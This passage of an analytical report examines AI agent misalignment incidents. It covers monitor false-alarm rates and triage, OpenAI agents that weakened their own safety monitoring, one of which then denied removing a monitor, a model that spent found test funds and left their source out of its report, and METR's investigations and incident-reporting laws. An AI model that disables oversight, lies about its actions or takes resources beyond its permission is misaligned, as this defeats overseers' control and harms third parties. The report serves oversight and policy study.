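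NIST may also separate the two subjects in its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The July breach would have fallen under both parts.

### The false-alarm problem

No lab could complete that record for every alert. Suppose a hypothetical monitor checks one million runs, 20 of which contain serious misconduct. It detects 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

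| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 serious cases | 16 | 4 |
| 999,980 other runs | About 1,000 | About 998,980 |

Staff receive about 1,016 alerts, of which 16 are real. Because serious cases are so rare, a monitor that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs still produces more than 60 false alarms for each real alert. Reading every alert, at 30 minutes each, would take one person more than 12 working weeks. After hundreds of false alarms, a reviewer may well dismiss a real alert.

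A pause can be justified even when an alert is probably false. If 16 of 1,016 alerts are real, pausing is worthwhile when the harm it could prevent is more than about 64 times the harm the pause causes. That is plausible when the pause affects one evaluation and could prevent a break-in at another company, but much less so when every alert stops a large training run. A lab therefore needs a way to reduce the load from alerts without missing the 16 real ones.

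Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher's view that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. The table compares reading every alert with three other methods.

| Method | Items staff read | Serious cases they would find on average |
|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 1,016 | 16 |
| Read a random tenth of the alerts | About 102 | 1.6 |
| Group alerts by shared fault and read one from each group | 138 | About 8 |
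| Have a second monitor screen the alerts first | About 64 | About 14 |

Reviewing a random sample of alerts reduces the work and the number of real cases it can be expected to find by the same proportion. A random tenth of the alerts would have about an 18% chance of including none of the 16 real ones. Sampling is therefore better suited to estimating how often alerts are false than to finding rare cases. Anthropic's earlier practice of checking only a sample of its evaluation transcripts had this weakness.

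Sampling the runs that the monitor didn't flag would tell staff even less about what it misses, because a random sample of 1,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including any of the four missed cases. Staff would learn more by planting test cases and counting how many the monitor catches. OpenAI's employees already do this with its coding agents, and the company plans to add automated tests of its controls.

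The figures for grouping are based on the assumptions that 900 of the false alarms come from 30 broken tasks, 30 from each, and that the other 100 have nothing in common. Another assumption is that half of the real alerts come from those tasks, at most one from each, because broken tasks can provoke misconduct. Staff who open one alert per task will probably see a harmless crash, repair the task and close the whole group, including any serious case in it. Explaining alerts as faults can therefore hide evidence even when each decision about an individual alert is reasonable.

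Grouping alerts works better if staff sort them by what the agent did. Runs in which agents contacted other runs would then appear together, regardless of which fault each agent had encountered, and a reviewer might notice that there were a dozen. This requires the grouping software to record the agent's conduct separately from the fault.

In the last row, the second monitor passes on 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 22% of the remaining alerts are real, so a person can reasonably investigate each one. However, the system now finds only 72% of the serious cases instead of 80%. The second monitor needs to differ from the first, because one that makes the same mistakes will dismiss far fewer of the false alerts. Staff should regularly plant real cases among the alerts to check whether the second monitor dismisses them.

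OpenAI's coding-agent monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs, or at most one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in this example. The monitor may be more accurate, or its threshold may be high enough to miss more cases, and the alert count alone isn't enough to tell which. According to Entre Líneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI*, the monitor reviewed each conversation within 30 minutes of it ending, so it could shorten the delay before a person looked but couldn't stop an agent partway through a task.

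The example treats every run as a separate event, but the July attack involved hundreds of agents. A monitor with a reasonable chance of detecting each one would almost certainly have flagged some of them. In such an incident, it matters more whether anyone connects the alerts and decides to act.

### Agents that weakened their own monitors

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed on its Alignment Research Blog that two of its agents had weakened the company's misalignment monitoring during internal coding work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

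On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic alerts to the security team. A researcher had asked it to create evaluation tasks from employees' feedback on Slack and told it not to send any messages. The agent later decided that this instruction also covered safety alerts. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that this happened 82 messages after the instruction, while the agent was repairing something else. Nobody received the alerts, but the monitor kept running and saving its results, so the evidence survived.

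On October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a developer's program while adapting the program to match another piece of code. Another agent had told it not to disable the monitor, even temporarily. When the developer asked the first agent whether it had removed the monitoring, it said no.

OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The company said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior" (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*).

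Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio* reports that OpenAI left two explanations open. The agents may have been harmlessly overpersistent and failed to understand why monitoring mattered, or they may tend to avoid monitoring.

The first explanation fits the October 3 case fairly well, because a ban on messages, read literally, covers an alert that arrives as a message. But SMARTmania reported that the agent had delegated part of the work to another agent, which at first advised against switching off the alerts and called it dangerous. That warning makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

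Over-literal obedience explains the October 6 case less well. It might account for the removal, since the code the agent was copying had no monitor, but it doesn't account for the false answer afterwards. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the agent "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. Reuters reported that it had "incorrectly claimed" not to have removed the monitor, and Entre Líneas reported that it answered that it had not removed any active monitor. An agent could give such an answer to hide what it had done, or because it was mistaken about what counted as active.

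OpenAI could help determine whether agents switch off monitors because they take instructions too literally or because they tend to avoid oversight. It could give them equally ambiguous instructions about monitors and about features with no safety role, such as a message announcing that a program has finished. Agents that are only too literal should switch off both at similar rates. If they switch off monitors much more often, that would suggest a tendency to avoid oversight. OpenAI says it is developing tests for this tendency, including whether models use motivated reasoning to justify it.

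OpenAI has kept the repair separate from the question of why the model behaved as it did, as the two-entry record would require. SMARTmania reported that the company is working on a system that would stop any category of work that lacks a documented safety justification. OpenAI's automatic reviewer now blocks attempts to disable monitoring, and the company wrote that it also wanted to understand "why models might seek to do so in the first place".

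OpenAI did not put either incident in its most severe category, and no system ended the agents' sessions automatically. No outside party was harmed, which supports the lower rating. But when an agent silences the alerts about its own conduct, staff may not learn whether anything worse followed. The October 16 guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover tampering with monitors, even if it has caused no damage.

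Two cases can't show how common the behavior is. The Korea Times reported that OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off, but did not give the total number of tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging if the monitor works equally well on both models. However, OpenAI acknowledged when it launched Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so some of the difference may be due to misaligned behavior that the monitor missed.

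## Independent investigation and legal duties to report

The escalation and closure rules that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August 2026 are internal, so each company judges whether its own staff followed them. Outside researchers have begun to examine the incidents, mostly on terms the companies set. The law requires developers to report some AI incidents, but few of those described so far clearly qualify.

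### What METR proposed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI said its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It proposed that developers keep a systematic log of misalignment incidents and investigate the worst in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

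METR wants an investigation to establish what the misbehavior was and how training and deployment produced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The first part covers which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. For the second, investigators would look for training runs that had reinforced the behavior, ask whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

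Investigators who find that a test was misconfigured have answered only a small part of these questions, and METR asks for extensive access so that they can answer the rest. The table compares that access with what the METR and Redwood investigators had when they examined the Hugging Face attack.

| Access METR proposed | What it would help to show | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
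| Running every model involved, in similar situations | Whether the behavior recurs, and what changes it | No access to the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | What the agents did and why | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | How the developer ran the agents and collected the data | Conversations with nine researchers |
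| Automated searches of training data | How often similar behavior occurred in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | Which parts taught the behavior | Outside the agreed scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation.

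### The survey of 44 incidents

METR had already collected incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It used the incidents as part of its evidence about whether agents might try something harmful.

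The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. METR rated each one on two scales, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Because of the word "knowingly", an agent that strayed onto the internet without realizing it would score low on overreach, however serious the result. The scales therefore rate the agent's conduct, not the fault that gave it the opportunity.

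METR drew the 44 known cases from public documents such as system cards, from incidents that companies reported to it privately, and from cheating in its own tests. The count can't be turned into a rate because there is no total number of runs, and it depends partly on how hard each company looked and how much it reported to METR. METR's tests were also deliberately hard, and it found that agents routinely overreach or deceive on hard tasks.

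The count would be a poor way to compare companies, and METR tried not to invite such comparisons. Any company could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, and all of them could redact or anonymize what they had shared. METR also admitted withholding some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

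### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, the day after METR's proposal appeared, OpenAI agreed to terms for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the records.

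The extra visits improved the evidence. The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is a poor guide to how many agents saw the message board and held back. For the third visit, OpenAI searched simply for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues report that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their findings significantly. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a less complete account and might not have known it.

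The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed. The first six closely matched questions in METR's July post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was a fair question given how much the impossible tasks contributed. The agreement left out three of METR's original questions: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse under other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training and could be addressed.

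The investigation therefore excluded almost all of METR's second question, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The period covered formally began on June 26, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators' report therefore doesn't assess the June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue, or the message boards that agents had used during training since May.

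OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. For example, they noted that OpenAI had redacted, as intellectual property, information about how it had trained and used the main research model.

### Was it independent?

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised its authors but accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive conditions and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

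Senator Josh Hawley raised the same limits when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI on September 9. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his complaints that the investigators couldn't query the model behind 95% of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. Hawley also wrote that OpenAI had known of the rogue behavior and let the evaluations continue. The investigators didn't determine when OpenAI became aware of the behavior, so their report can't settle that charge. OpenAI's own account of June 27 is better evidence for it, although the staff on duty that day don't seem to have understood what they had found.

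Wijk and colleagues had practical reasons to accept the terms. They thought it very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while OpenAI's understanding was still changing. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which no outsider could have seen if they had refused, and the right to publish a description of the terms. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating misalignment incidents.

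Both sides have a point, because the terms restricted the subject of the investigation much more than they seem to have restricted its findings. The investigators reported that agents had joined an attack they recognized as unethical, and they disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on agents looking for solutions. OpenAI would probably not have allowed either statement if it had dictated the conclusions. But it could still steer the public's attention by choosing which questions the investigators could ask, and it excluded questions about its staff and its training.

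Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue that only a public body can fix this. Their Guardian article, summarized in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, pointed out that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB, who could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Investigations would have clear triggers and cover only the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for the NTSB. A similar duty for AI developers might have kept the messages from the old package server available to the investigators.

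The companies have since voluntarily promised more access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that the terms fell well short of the promise. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less expansive than METR's own proposal for such assessments. Apollo will still have four months inside the company, much longer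 than six days.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such significant commercial ties. An evaluator that could lose other contracts with a lab would have more reason than METR to accept a convenient explanation, such as a bug or misconfiguration.

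### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also been investigating Claude's intrusions, with the broad access to records and staff that Anthropic described in September. Tom's Guide reported in early October that the investigation was under way. METR's list of publications had no report on it as of late November, so the only detailed evidence about why Claude attacked real companies still comes from Anthropic.

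Two other METR reviews of Anthropic are easy to confuse with that investigation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication review.

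The second is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, which concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the review followed an 11-week investigation and confirms that it is separate from the work on the hacking incidents. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

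The second review shows that METR will contradict a company that controls its access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review, which covered research productivity, took 11 weeks, and an investigation of several intrusions and the training behind them could easily take as long.

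### What three laws require

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
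| What developers must report | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception of the developer by a model | A definition close to California's | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment |
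| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

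None of these laws exempts an incident because its cause was a misconfigured test. But they usually cover only harm much greater than anything the incidents of 2026 caused. California law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No agent described here has killed or injured anyone, and nobody has reported losses close to that size.

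The clause on deception is the only one in SB 53 that doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exemption covers only deception that a test was designed to elicit, because "this behavior" refers to the deception. If researchers build a test to see whether a model will deceive them and it does, they don't have to report it. OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well agents attack software, so the exemption doesn't seem to cover agents that falsified their transcripts during that test. It fits a misconfiguration even less well, because a misconfiguration is a mistake and isn't designed to elicit any behavior.

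The Hugging Face attack might therefore have been reportable, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. The agents used deceptive techniques to try to fool an automated scorer, which may or may not count as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The law doesn't appear to require that the deception succeed, so the attack could be reportable even if OpenAI's monitors received accurate logs, as the company says they did. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it has an interest in the answer.

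The intrusions by Anthropic's models probably fall outside the clause. By Anthropic's account, the models didn't hide what they did, and nothing else in California's definition fits. Anthropic decided in September to call the models' actions misaligned, but that would have made no difference under SB 53. A model can knowingly attack a real company without triggering the law, as long as it doesn't hide the attack and nobody gets hurt.

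In October, an OpenAI agent removed a monitor from a developer's program and then denied doing so. This case fits better because the agent was doing ordinary coding work, not undergoing an evaluation. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the agent meant to deceive and whether the case demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk.

New York's amended law leads to much the same results, but faster. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have fit these incidents better, although a developer could still have argued that a model told to hack was doing what its user requested.

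The European definition refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", so calling an event a malfunction doesn't take it outside the law. It is harder to decide whether an event is "serious", because stolen credentials and a few copied code repositories may not amount to serious harm to property. The code of practice is more specific. It gives companies that sign it five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. The Hugging Face attack fits that description fairly well. It is less certain how the rules apply to a research model that its developer never put on the European market. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it isn't bound by the code's deadlines.

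The code also has stricter requirements than the American laws for what a report should contain. Signatories must supply a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including safeguard failures. A report that said only that a contractor had left internet access enabled would not meet this requirement.

Reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident, and the European code's five-day deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If staff have recorded an agent's intrusion as a server fault, neither period has begun. The public may not learn much even from a timely report, because California keeps the reports out of public records, though it will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. SB 53 also lets members of the public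 report incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face needn't wait for the developer.

Federal law still imposes no general duty to report. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting is voluntary. He supports bills that would create independent oversight. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds that no federal framework requires outside assessment of the agents companies use internally, among which METR found many of its cases.

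Anthropic disclosed that agents had, among other things, sent false information to the Philadelphia police and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. In October, after this disclosure, the Trump administration obliged AI companies to notify those affected by their models and fix the problems, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The article cites no legal basis for this obligation, and elsewhere says the government called on developers to secure their systems. Whether or not the measure is binding, notifying victims would tell them what had happened but would not give investigators any evidence.

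### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI has acknowledged that no clear standard exists for reporting misalignment, and promised to help develop one. In September it announced a new system for disclosing incidents and described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. OpenAI still decides what is concerning enough to publish, so the system is one company's practice rather than a common standard.

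A later case report describes an OpenAI research model that needed test cryptocurrency during a training task on June 26 and couldn't get it from the usual sources. The model searched for accounts that it could open with publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough funds and spent some of them. The tokens had no monetary value. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts that the model first considered whether this was ethical, then decided that the funds were effectively abandoned. The model left the source of the funds out of its final report.

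OpenAI's report covers both the environment and the model's conduct, although OpenAI could have described the case as only a failure to restrict internet access. OpenAI announced safeguards against live access in such cases, and it wrote that the model had relied on its own view of the likely harm when it should have had the owner's consent. The case was too small to fall under any of the three laws.

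OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25, 91 days after it happened. A 15-day reporting deadline starting at discovery would have allowed a report as late as 106 days after the incident. Such deadlines do not shorten the delay before discovery, which depends on monitoring and on searches of old transcripts.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several senators agreed but that the hearing ended without a decision on what to do next.

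### How a label enters the public record

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects news of AI incidents. The monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* describes the models' unauthorized access as the direct result of a malfunction due to "misconfigured test environments." The monitor marks this text as AI-generated, and the OECD cautions that entries don't represent its official views.

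The entry is right about the misconfiguration and classes the event as an AI incident in which the models played a central part, but it doesn't list the models' conduct as a separate cause. It mentions a temporary halt in training, which Anthropic announced on August 31, so the text probably dates from then or later. Anthropic also blamed two alignment issues that day, but the summary gives only the explanation from July. The entry counts three affected organizations and begins in April, so it doesn't include the January intrusion that Anthropic disclosed on September 9.

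A researcher using such entries to count the causes of AI incidents would count this one as a technical malfunction. If many companies explain incidents the same way and many databases repeat their explanations, the totals will make misconfiguration appear to fully explain far more incidents than the evidence supports. The entry's other labels aren't reliable either. It lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although Anthropic was testing the models' ability to attack.

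*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a format that would preserve more information. It sorts contributing factors into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. An incident can involve all three. The paper also recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. In this format, an entry for Anthropic could record the open connection as a contextual factor and the models' motivated reasoning as a cognitive one. A later investigator could then revise either without erasing the other.
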